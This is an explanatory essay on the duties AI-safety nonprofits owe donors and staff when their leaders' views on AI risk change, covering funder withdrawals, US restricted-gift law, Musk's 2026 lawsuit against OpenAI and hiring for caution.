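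The group can't return all of the $2.4 million, because it has commitments to its staff. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, estimated in 2024 that each additional employee cost between $83,000 and $140,000 a year, including travel and training. If the invented group has 12 staff at the top of that range, they cost $140,000 a month, and rent and computing make up the other $60,000 of its monthly spending. Suppose staff contracts promise three months' notice and two months' severance pay. Closing the group would then take $600,000 in running costs during the notice period and $280,000 in severance, leaving $1.52 million.

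Leaders should put staff before donors. The staff took their jobs because of the same appeal that persuaded the donors, and the donors knew their gifts would pay salaries. But leaders shouldn't add to their commitments to staff by hiring more people for a project they have begun to doubt.

A refund lets donors choose again what to do with their money. If the group closes and divides the $1.52 million in proportion to the original gifts, the foundation gets $1.14 million, the investor $304,000 and the small donors $76,000 between them. Proportional shares seem fairest, because the donors didn't choose the order in which the group spent their gifts. If the group instead treated the oldest gifts as spent first, and the foundation had given last, the foundation would get everything. But tracing several hundred small donors could use up much of their $76,000.

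A regrant keeps the money funding work on the original problem, which most of the small donors would probably want. The leaders shouldn't choose the recipient alone, since people who no longer believe in a problem are poor judges of who is best at solving it. They would also have a conflict of interest if they picked an organisation they hoped to join. The donors could choose, or an independent adviser could choose for them. If several of the researchers still fear loss of control, the best recipient may be a new group they set up, which would save some jobs and perhaps some severance pay.

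The leaders could also ask donors to let them keep the money for the new plan. Donors can only give meaningful consent if they know the plan and have a real chance to refuse. For the small donors, it may be enough to offer an easy way to object by a certain date, but the leaders should get an explicit answer from both the foundation and the investor.

If the investor refuses and everyone else agrees, the group can return the investor's full share of the balance, $480,000. It would still have money for 9.6 months, so it wouldn't have to dismiss anyone immediately. If the foundation refuses, returning its $1.8 million share would leave $600,000, enough for the notice period but not for severance. The group would probably have to close, and the foundation should then accept $1.14 million instead, so that the staff get what their contracts promise.

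Finally, the leaders could finish the original research. People often do good work on projects they wouldn't have chosen, and a sceptic may notice flaws that a believer would miss. If the group does the research well until month 30, the donors get what they paid for, and the leaders can meanwhile raise new money for the economics by describing that work honestly. This is the best option if they can still do the original research conscientiously. If they can't, a refund or regrant would be better than spending the whole $2.4 million on a year of half-hearted work.

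### When the funder changes its mind

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a few areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It explained that working in so many areas had overstretched it, apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

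Moskovitz gave a more personal explanation in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post by Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive. He said every area he funded took some of his energy, which he found harder to give where he lacked conviction. The areas that lost funding included the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. The animal charities have described the effects in most detail, and their experience is relevant to any field that depends on one large funder.

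Wild Animal Initiative had been getting about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly half its budget. It did not have to change its purpose to suit the funder, and it didn't. Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay the rest of the $6 million it had committed for the three years to June 2026. This was the right outcome because the charity was still doing the work the grant was meant to support, so the funder's new priorities did not entitle it to withhold the remaining money. The leaders in the invented case should bear the consequences of departing from the understanding behind the gifts, whereas here it was the funder that had departed from it.

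A grantee that follows its funder may also wrong its other donors. If a charity gets half its money from a foundation and half from other people, and changes direction to keep the foundation's support, it owes the other donors the same notice and choice it would owe them if its own leaders had changed their minds. The foundation may also change its mind again. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the moral standing of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case, so a group that had abandoned such work to please it in June 2024 would have regretted doing so.

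Grantees got different amounts of warning. Counting from the June announcement, Wild Animal Initiative had two years of committed funding left. The Shrimp Welfare Project had 18 months, according to its reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, although it depended on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its money. New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program had about 14 months. These differences seem to reflect when each grant was due to end more than how much time each group needed.

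A grantee that depends heavily on one funder should probably get at least a year to adjust. Wild Animal Initiative waited until early 2025 to settle its cuts because it first needed to see how much it could raise by the end of 2024. Replacing a large funder takes much longer. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, made a non-binding commitment to fill the gap through 2026, but Wild Animal Initiative calculated that the extra $1 million would add only three months to its runway at its current rate of spending. It aimed to be able to operate without either funder by the end of 2027, three and a half years after the announcement.

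Open Philanthropy has sometimes given groups more time through an exit grant, a last payment before it stops supporting them. Good Ventures' *New York University* (2024) records one of $200,000 to the wild animal programme, made the month after the announcement. Open Philanthropy had made exit grants before that decision, including in AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* reproduces the description of one from October 2023, of about $1.87 million, meant to cover roughly a year of the centre's operations. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* describes another, of $423,500, to a group working on AI policy.

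A funder that has paid everything it promised hasn't broken its word by stopping, even if the grantee hoped for renewal. If leaving were too expensive, funders would also be slower to try unfamiliar areas. But a funder that has supplied most of a group's budget for years knows that people have taken jobs and started projects because of its money, so it should give the group about a year of funding after telling it that support will end. It can do that by honouring a grant that still has a year or more to run, as Wild Animal Initiative's did, or by adding an exit grant if the current one is about to end. A funder that supplied only a small part of the budget owes much less.

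People other than the grantee can also lose funding. Wild Animal Initiative planned to pass on $670,000 to outside researchers instead of $2 million, because it wasn't sure it could keep its grants programme going. Those researchers had no say in the decision and may never have dealt with Open Philanthropy.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy didn't publish a list of the areas they were leaving, so other donors had to work out which areas were losing funding. A funder this large should publish one, because people will otherwise start projects in fields it no longer supports. The list doesn't have to name grantees. Wild Animal Initiative understood that at least one of the charities the Navigation Fund was helping feared bad publicity if the fund named it. A list of areas would have exposed the charities less while still helping other donors find the gaps.

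## What can donors enforce in court?

An organisation may owe its donors notice or even a refund that no court would order. US courts consider narrower questions: whether the donor attached a purpose to the gift, whether the charity accepted that purpose, whether the court will hear this particular donor, and whether the donor sued in time. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, satisfied the court enough on the first three questions to get a trial in 2026, but lost because he had sued too late.

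### What makes a gift restricted

A gift is restricted when the donor gives it for a particular purpose and the charity accepts it on those terms. The terms may appear in a grant agreement or a letter, or in the charity's appeal if it asked for money for one named project. A board can also set money aside for a project, but that isn't a legal restriction, because the board can reverse its decision.

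Courts often treat a restricted gift as a charitable trust, which means the charity holds the money for the purpose the donor named. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Musk's case, explains that a gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust, while an outright gift for the charity's general purposes does not.

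This is less clear than it sounds, because a research hospital would have spent part of an outright gift on medical research anyway. The judge accepted that a donor can create a trust for something the charity already does. So a donor who gives "for research on keeping AI systems under human control" may have restricted the gift, even if the recipient studies nothing else. A donor who gives "to support your work" almost certainly hasn't restricted the gift.

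### How a charity can change a restriction

The main statute is the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. Under the Act, the simplest way for a charity to remove or change a restriction on a gift is to get the donor's written consent. The charity must still use the money for one of its own charitable purposes.

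If the donor has died or won't agree to change a restriction, the charity generally has to go to court and notify the state attorney general. A court can fairly easily change a term about how the charity manages a fund, such as a ban on selling certain shares, if unforeseen circumstances have made the term harmful. It can change the fund's purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Under the model law, a charity can change the restriction on a fund that is under $25,000 and over 20 years old without going to court, after notifying the attorney general and waiting 60 days, though states have altered the size and age limits.

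The power to change a purpose comes from an older court doctrine called cy pres, Norman French for "as near as possible", which requires the new purpose to stay close to the old one. Suppose a donor funds safety tests of one AI model and the developer then withdraws the model. A court would probably let the charity test the model's successor, but would be much less likely to approve a study of AI and wages.

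This doctrine offers little help to a director who has stopped believing in the problem. The research is still possible and lawful. "Wasteful" usually describes a fund far larger than its purpose can use, and a purpose doesn't become wasteful because the managers now think it unimportant. A court might take a different view if almost every expert agreed that the danger had passed, but experts are nowhere near agreeing on that about AI risk. The director would have to persuade the donor to agree to a change or carry out the research.

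### Directors and the attorney general

Directors have legal duties even when they spend unrestricted money. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and take decisions seriously, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests before their own. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purposes, while others treat this as part of loyalty. A board can usually amend those purposes for the future, but in some states, including California, it may still have to spend the charity's existing assets on the old ones.

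California's leading case on who may enforce these duties involved an organisation whose leaders had changed their minds. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), most trustees of a college of osteopathy, then a separate branch of medicine, wanted it to teach conventional medicine instead. A minority of the trustees sued, and the California Supreme Court let them proceed, although until then only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state. A dissenting director of an AI safety organisation may therefore be in a better position to sue than most of its donors.

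The attorney general has this role because a charity exists for the benefit of the public, and the public can't sue as a body. If everyone who had ever donated or benefited could sue, a charity might spend much of its income on lawyers. The court in *Holt* took that concern seriously but thought it had little force when trustees sue, because they are few and already responsible for the charity. It also recognised that one public official can't realistically watch every charity in the state. An attorney general may have no spare staff or may prefer a quick settlement, and donors can't compel action.

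### Three donors who went to court

A donor can restrict a gift and still be unable to enforce the restriction in court. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport matching grants for scholarships in medical subjects. The university later closed its nursing school and, according to the foundation, moved the money into its general funds. In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved a right to enforce the gift and the state's statute on charitable funds did not give it one.

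A New York appeals court was more sympathetic to Adele Smithers. Her husband had pledged $10 million to Roosevelt Hospital in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre, and the hospital used part of the money to buy a mansion for it. In 1995, after his death, the hospital announced that it would sell the building. The attorney general found that the hospital had moved money out of the centre's fund, and negotiated the return of some of it. Smithers thought the settlement inadequate and sued on behalf of his estate. A trial court dismissed her case, but in 2001 the appeals court ruled in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* that the estate could sue alongside the attorney general. The judges pointed out that a donor and the attorney general may want different things, as they did in this case.

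The Robertson family had a more reliable way into court because it held seats on the board overseeing its gift. Marie Robertson gave $35 million in 1961 to support graduate training at Princeton for careers in government, especially in international affairs. A separate foundation held the money, and the family had a minority of its board seats. In 2002 her children and other relatives sued, alleging that Princeton had spent the money on other things and that too few graduates entered government. The parties settled in 2008 before trial. Princeton kept control of the endowment, then worth several hundred million dollars, and the foundation agreed to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation with the original aim. The family got something from the case, but it took six years and cost more than most donors could afford.

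California has gone further than Connecticut in letting donors sue. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery and complained that the university hadn't appointed anyone who met the conditions. The donor did not ask for the money back. The court let the donor sue. The gift agreement said the money would pass to another medical school if the university failed to meet the terms, which gave the donor something definite to enforce.

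### What Musk gave and what he was told

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that its technology should benefit the public, that it would seek to make the technology open source, and that nobody would run it for private gain. According to the undisputed record in the January 2026 order, Musk gave $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. News reports give higher totals, about $44 million in The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) and about $45 million in Fortune (2025), but the court's figures are safer.

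By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more capital than donors could supply. Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would provide cash. In September he told them either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman also said he would like to continue with it.

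Brockman's private notes from that November are the most damaging evidence in the case. He wrote that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a company with a social purpose that can pay investors. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

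These notes are better evidence that Musk was misled than that he gave most of his money because of it. He had already stopped his quarterly payments in 2017, and after he left the board in February 2018 he paid just under $10 million more, all for rent. Even if he relied on the assurances he heard in late 2017, he had already given most of his $38 million by then. OpenAI argued this, and the judge replied that it affected how much Musk could recover and when he had to sue, but didn't make the statements harmless.

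In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn only a capped return. It then moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all its employees out of the nonprofit. Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet just over six months before the launch and a draft announcement five days before it, and Musk had replied to neither. But one draft stated that investors "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman told Musk the cap was over $250 billion.

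In March 2018, before Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit company on top of it.

### Whether Musk could sue at all

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. His main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to be open source and remain a nonprofit, and that OpenAI had broken both terms. He also claimed two kinds of fraud, as well as unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit it received at his expense.

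In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. But she said if the donations had created a trust, fairness would favour Musk. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence.

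In January 2026, the judge dealt more fully with standing, the right to bring a case. OpenAI argued that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an influential legal summary from 1959, supports that view, but its 2012 successor lists the person who created the trust among those who may sue. The judge followed the newer version because California courts have increasingly done so. She added that Musk had a special interest in the trust anyway, since he had kept a right to advise on his donations and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

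OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any claim by donating through intermediaries. Much of his money had gone through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to one of these gets an immediate tax deduction and then recommends charities, but the fund's sponsor legally owns the money and may ignore the advice. The judge held that donating this way didn't remove Musk's standing, particularly as the sponsors had sent the money where he advised. An earlier ruling against a donor to such a fund had concerned a very different complaint, about the sponsor's fees. This part of the order could help many ordinary donors, who often give through such funds.

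OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, but the judge applied California law because OpenAI's headquarters, main activities and accumulated charitable assets were in California. A nonprofit therefore can't assume that the law of the state where it is incorporated will apply. Donors can't rely on the ruling either, because it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law and doesn't bind California's state courts or courts in Connecticut.

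### Whether there was a trust

Standing let Musk argue that there was a trust, but he still had to prove it. OpenAI argued that he had made an outright gift for its general purposes. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations came with no conditions.

The evidence was mixed. Musk testified that he had attached the two terms, and his 2017 ultimatum shows that he cared a lot about one of them. But OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and his own Tesla proposal is hard to reconcile with a condition that OpenAI always remain a nonprofit. In January the judge had to decide only whether a reasonable person could find for Musk, and she thought one could. She did not find that OpenAI had made or broken the promise. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported the ruling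 as a refusal to throw out the claim.

Musk also argued that the rule about general gifts applies only to members of the public, not to a charity's founders. The judge called this argument novel and unsupported, and said she didn't need to decide it. Donors can't assume that a court will read extra terms into their gift because they helped to start the organisation.

### The trial and the verdict

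By the time of the trial, Musk was asking for far more than his donations. In April 2026 he revised his requested remedies to include Altman's resignation and a restructuring of the company (Daily Journal, *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead*, 2026). Reports of the sum at stake range from $134 billion to $180 billion. The higher figure, which SiliconANGLE (2026) took from CNBC, was the most that OpenAI and Microsoft together might have had to give up.

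Musk founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023, and asked the judge to exclude evidence about its business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) mostly refused in a pretrial order, because his credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue. A donor with no competing company would not have had his motives questioned on that ground.

After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, because US judges normally decide such claims themselves, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and confirmed it in a written order two days later.

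The deadline for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* (2026). The time runs from when the donor learned of the wrong, or should have. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the jury found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, which was three years before he filed suit.

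Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change, so he understood it only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. The omissions from Altman's draft give this some support. But Musk had testified that he began to suspect he was being "swindled" in 2017, and he received the term sheet in 2018. In September 2020, the month of his last rent payment, he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. It is hard to see how he could have written that and still had no reason to investigate until 2023.

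The judge had refused to dismiss the case for lateness in January, when she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour. After the trial she could weigh the evidence, and she quickly accepted the verdict, telling the court that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The jurors found Musk's claims late, so they skipped the remaining questions, as instructed on the verdict form, and never decided whether his gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), they also didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. Both sides overstated the verdict, because the jury made no finding on most of what Musk alleged. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", as Daily Journal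 reported. Musk said the only question was when the defendants had stolen a charity.

### Whether Musk has appealed

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That announcement didn't start an appeal, although several headlines described him as appealing. The court had split the case into two phases, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal immediately.

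Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary covering the case to 10 August, reports that the judge had not granted this request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The second phase, mainly about competition law, was continuing, and in July the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. xAI filed an appeal over the summer in a different lawsuit, which International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) says concerns alleged theft of trade secrets about data centres.

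An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts mostly review questions of law, and the date by which Musk should have known about the change is a question of fact. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge made this point. If Musk won the appeal, it would probably lead to more proceedings about the trust rather than an immediate order against OpenAI.

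### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

During Musk's case, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were using their own powers over the same charity. Delaware's had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because its charitable assets were there. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and needed both officials not to oppose the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions.

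Several of the conditions concerned safety. On safety and security issues, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair can observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI promised to give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

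This was more than any donor had obtained. The attorneys general didn't have to prove that anyone had attached terms to a gift, and they could negotiate before the restructuring took effect. But they allowed the change of structure that Musk most objected to, and only they can readily enforce the conditions. If a future attorney general loses interest, a donor who thinks the committee is too timid can do little more than write a letter of complaint. The conditions also don't cover open source, the other term that Musk claimed to have attached.

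### A donor to a small research group

Suppose someone gives $50,000 to a small California nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape human control. The receipt describes the gift as unrestricted. A year later the director decides that the danger is slight, and the group switches to studying AI's effect on economic growth. The donor wants the unspent money back.

The claim for breach of trust will probably fail at the first step, because the donor gave for general purposes. The director's worry about AI at the time doesn't help her claim, and neither does the fact that she would never have given otherwise, because a motive for giving isn't a term of the gift. The donor should still search her old emails. If she had written that the money was only for work on loss of control, and the director had agreed, she could argue that the receipt misdescribed the gift. Courts would give that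 exchange much more weight than anything the director wrote on a forum.

A donor can prove fraud only if the director was dishonest when he asked for the money. She would have to show that he made a false statement of fact, or a promise he didn't intend to keep, in order to get the gift, and that she reasonably relied on it. A promise he made sincerely in January does not become fraudulent because he changed his mind in June. But he might have committed fraud if he told a friend in December that he was finished with AI risk, then sent out an appeal promising two more years of research on it. Few donors will see private notes like Brockman's, and they usually have to sue to find out whether any exist.

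The group's articles of incorporation, which set out its legal purposes, may matter more than the receipt. If the stated purpose is "scientific research and education", a study of economic growth fits easily and the directors have broken no duty by approving it. If the purpose is "reducing catastrophic risks from AI", the donor has a reasonable complaint to the attorney general, even if her gift was unrestricted. Complaining is free, but an office that supervises many thousands of charities may not spend much time on $50,000. She could also look for a director who disagrees with the change, since directors can bring cases that donors can't.

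A donor shouldn't wait to see how things turn out. In California she would have three years to bring a trust or fraud claim, probably counted from when a reasonable person would have noticed the problem. A public announcement of the new programme would be an obvious starting point. A friendly assurance that the old work will resume may persuade her to hold off, but it won't necessarily pause the time limit.

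Even if she won, she probably wouldn't get her money back. Her gift was irrevocable and she may have taken a tax deduction for it, so a court would usually order the organisation to spend the money on the agreed purpose or pass it to another charity that will. Her legal fees could easily exceed the $50,000. If the director offers to pass the unspent money to a group still working on loss of control, she should take the offer, because a court would be unlikely to give her anything better.

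## Should an organisation hire or keep people who are less worried about AI risk?

Donors can rarely get a gift back when the people they funded change their minds. Some critics of Epoch therefore thought it should have acted much earlier, when choosing staff. Chris Leong argued this soon after the Mechanize announcement, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong disputed it at length.

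### Leong's argument and the replies

Employers usually judge candidates by the work they will do in the job. Leong thought this short-sighted, because a job also gives people skills, contacts and standing that they keep after they leave. For example, three years as associate director of a respected research group must help somebody raise money from investors. An employer should therefore ask whether it wants the candidate to have more influence in the world.

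Leong agreed that forecasting groups and evaluators benefit from having staff with varied views, who can correct one another's biases, and from other people in the field talking to them freely. But he thought this works only if staff who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to speed it up for profit. If they do, people will share less, and funders who fear existential risk will have less reason to support the group, however good its research. He was talking only about whom to hire and fund, and said everyone should still listen to the best forecasters, whatever those forecasters think of AI risk.

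He added, however, that a diligent, honest, wise and responsible person may be worth empowering even if their views are in many ways the opposite of the employer's. Agreement matters when the employer can't count on those qualities. This is sensible but hard to apply. An interviewer can learn in ten minutes whether a candidate expects AI to take over but may need years to judge whether the candidate is wise, so busy employers will be tempted to treat opinions as evidence of character.

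An Epoch employee called Leong's attitude a "recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that the safety community would suffer if it relied only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. The objection is strong for forecasting. If a group hires ten researchers because they all expect transformative AI within ten years, readers learn very little from their agreement about the date.

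People can worry about AI risk without believing that AI is close. Someone may expect human-level AI to take decades and still think it dangerous, or have no idea when it will arrive but want developers to go slowly. Another commenter overlooked such people in arguing that Epoch had to either accept that some staff would see nothing wrong with founding an AI company, or hire only people who thought AI was both close and dangerous, and publish biased forecasts. The person who pointed out this omission thought existential risk from AI was low, perhaps around 1 in 1,000, and considered even that very bad.

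An organisation can therefore choose cautious people without screening them by their forecasts. One of Mechanize's founders had said on Epoch's own video channel that human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away. A rule against employing people with such long forecasts would have excluded him, but also many people who would never have founded such a company.

MATS, the training programme, works with people who hold very different forecasts. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, compared the programme to an index fund in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, because it backs many different theories of how to make AI safe. He prefers not to voice strong opinions about when advanced AI will arrive. The host asked whether somebody who expected advanced AI in 2063 would feel alone at MATS, and Kidd said there was plenty of room for work that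 would take that long to produce results.

### How to select for caution

Low pay is one possible filter. Ryan Kidd argues in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that safety programmes should pay less than technology internships, because accepting a lower salary is a costly signal of commitment. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 in 2023 so that it could support more fellows, then to $30 after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept that. In a separate survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay.

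Low pay should deter people who mainly want money, but it also deters people with children or debts. It doesn't detect sincere optimists. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize told Leong that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and somebody who believes that might accept a low salary too. Being willing to live on a stipend for ten weeks is also weak evidence of how someone will respond if an investor offers them millions years later.

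Leong proposed hiring for honesty and good faith, and agreeing with staff which actions would betray the organisation's mission. ChatGPT wrote the answer he posted, but he said he fully endorsed it. His critic replied that a weak norm wouldn't stop anyone, while a strong one would drive away the independent thinkers a forecasting group needs. Leong's posted answer had already included a similar concern, that the people most willing to accept such a norm may be those who already fear AI.

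The strength of this objection depends on what the norm requires. An optimist can easily agree to tell the organisation before they start talking to investors, but a promise never to work on capabilities rules out what they may consider the most useful career available. An employer that wants varied views should prefer narrow requests like the first. It can also ask candidates what they would do if they came to think the risk was small, and whether they have ever turned down something lucrative because it might harm others. Candidates can lie, but many will not have thought about these questions before and will answer candidly.

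Some commenters thought Epoch's mistake was its choice of projects and leaders. One suggested that it should not have given Tamay Besiroglu a senior role, although he had been associate director from the day Epoch launched. Leong doubted that an employer could hire a capable person and then refuse to ever promote them. But organisations often decide that an excellent specialist would make a poor manager. Leaders also choose which projects to start, so their attitude to AI risk affects the work more than an analyst's does. A stricter test for leadership posts seems fair if candidates know about it when they join.

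### How many people go into capabilities work?

Screening is more useful if many people would otherwise leave to build AI. No one has published good figures on how many staff of AI safety organisations do this, but there are some for people who have been through training programmes. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that such programmes might contribute to capabilities work.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which had ended by the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

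MATS first put that last figure at 7%. It then removed two people who had not finished the programme in the period studied, and two more whose replies arrived too late for the main analysis. Including the two late replies would give 3 people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it left out other late replies as well. Two people's answers can almost triple the estimate, so it is weak evidence.

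It is also unclear what counts as capabilities work. Of the three alumni who ticked that box, one worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Another described the job as both alignment and pretraining, and the third was helping start-ups that were meant to improve AI safety. Safety staff at the big laboratories generally ticked the alignment box, and some ticked both.

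About 85 alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field had the least reason to. If one in ten of the alumni who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. A member of MATS's team later said that records following alumni over time showed eight people in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role, compared with 56 to 1 in the 2024 survey. The team member didn't give a breakdown, so the difference could come from newer alumni, a broader definition or better tracking of people who ignore surveys.

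For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine fellowships and judged that around 80% still worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader's question, he estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of those 30 probably work in policy or security, and the count would leave out any fellows who do capabilities work at smaller firms.

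Clay made these judgements quickly, partly with AI tools, and calls them directional. He thinks his profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS when MATS counted 446. One reader suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer thought MATS worth listing, which would make the 80% figure too high.

MATS ran another survey in 2025, with 123 respondents, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer. In its table of results, at least half the respondents in every group are at a leading AI laboratory and at least 83% are at an AI safety organisation, so many people must be counted in both columns. The table doesn't show how many of those at laboratories work on capabilities.

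Studies of effective altruism as a whole have found higher losses. In 2018 Joey Savoie, a founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, reviewed 38 people he had known in the movement five years earlier and judged that slightly more than half had drifted away. Peter Hurford roughly estimated from the movement's own surveys that about 60% of people stay for at least four or five years, though he had to infer departures from who stopped answering or appearing in later surveys. Both measured involvement in the movement rather than concern about AI, so they would count someone who stopped attending meetings but still feared AI as a loss, but not someone who kept attending while building more capable models.

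### What the figures leave out

People leave for many reasons besides a change of view. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* cites a recent survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and burned-out people may have been more inclined to respond. The essay also describes someone who arrived at a summer residency almost certain they would make a major life change to work on AI safety, then burned out and returned to a more conventional path.

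None of these studies tracked people's estimates of AI risk, so they can't show whether someone who joined a pretraining team had stopped worrying. Finding out would require asking the same people about their beliefs every year, recording each job change, and getting answers from those who had left the field.

The available figures suggest that strict screening would do more harm than good for most posts. Suppose 5 of every 100 people hired would later go into capabilities work, and an interview test catches three of them but wrongly rejects a fifth of the other 95. The employer would turn away 19 people who would have caused no trouble in order to stop three who might have, and a real test could easily be worse.

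Averages also give every departure the same weight. A large laboratory would probably have filled a junior post with someone else, whereas Mechanize might not exist without its founders. One commenter argued that even heavy losses to capabilities work could be tolerable because capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers. In his made-up example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and adding 500 to each group cuts the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But 500 more capabilities researchers could also bring dangerous systems sooner. Careful screening makes most sense for the few posts that give people a lot of standing or access to confidential work.

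### When a current employee becomes less worried

An employee has a stronger claim on an organisation than a job applicant does. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* argues that a field which encourages people to leave careers and move cities takes on some responsibility for what happens to them. The essay is mainly about burnout and poor management, but its argument also applies to someone who moved across the country to study AI risk and found the evidence less alarming than expected.

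What an employer can reasonably ask of staff depends on the job. A campaigner whose job is to tell legislators that AI could kill everyone, but who no longer believes it, has to either deceive them or stop doing the job properly. Lawyers may argue for clients they doubt because judges know this is a lawyer's role, but legislators assume campaigners are sincere.

Measurement is different because recording how often a model completes a task takes skill and honesty, and another researcher can rerun the test to check the result. Mixed views may even improve the work. When a model's behaviour is ambiguous, a worried researcher and an unworried one can classify it independently, then discuss any disagreement.

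Many jobs combine work that others can check with choices that are harder to check. A research director may report every result accurately but still chooses what to study, and colleagues can't rerun a study that was never done. For such jobs, an employer should ask whether a competent colleague who disagreed with the person would notice if their views were distorting the work. The employer should ask the same question about someone who becomes much more worried about AI risk and starts to choose only the tests likely to produce frightening results.

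Employers have several ways to respond:

| Response | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Open dissent | Measurement and most research | Colleagues punish the dissenter informally |
| Recusal from particular decisions | Staff with a personal interest in the outcome | Only worried people remain to decide |
| Reassignment | Advocates with other useful skills | The new post is a disguised demotion |
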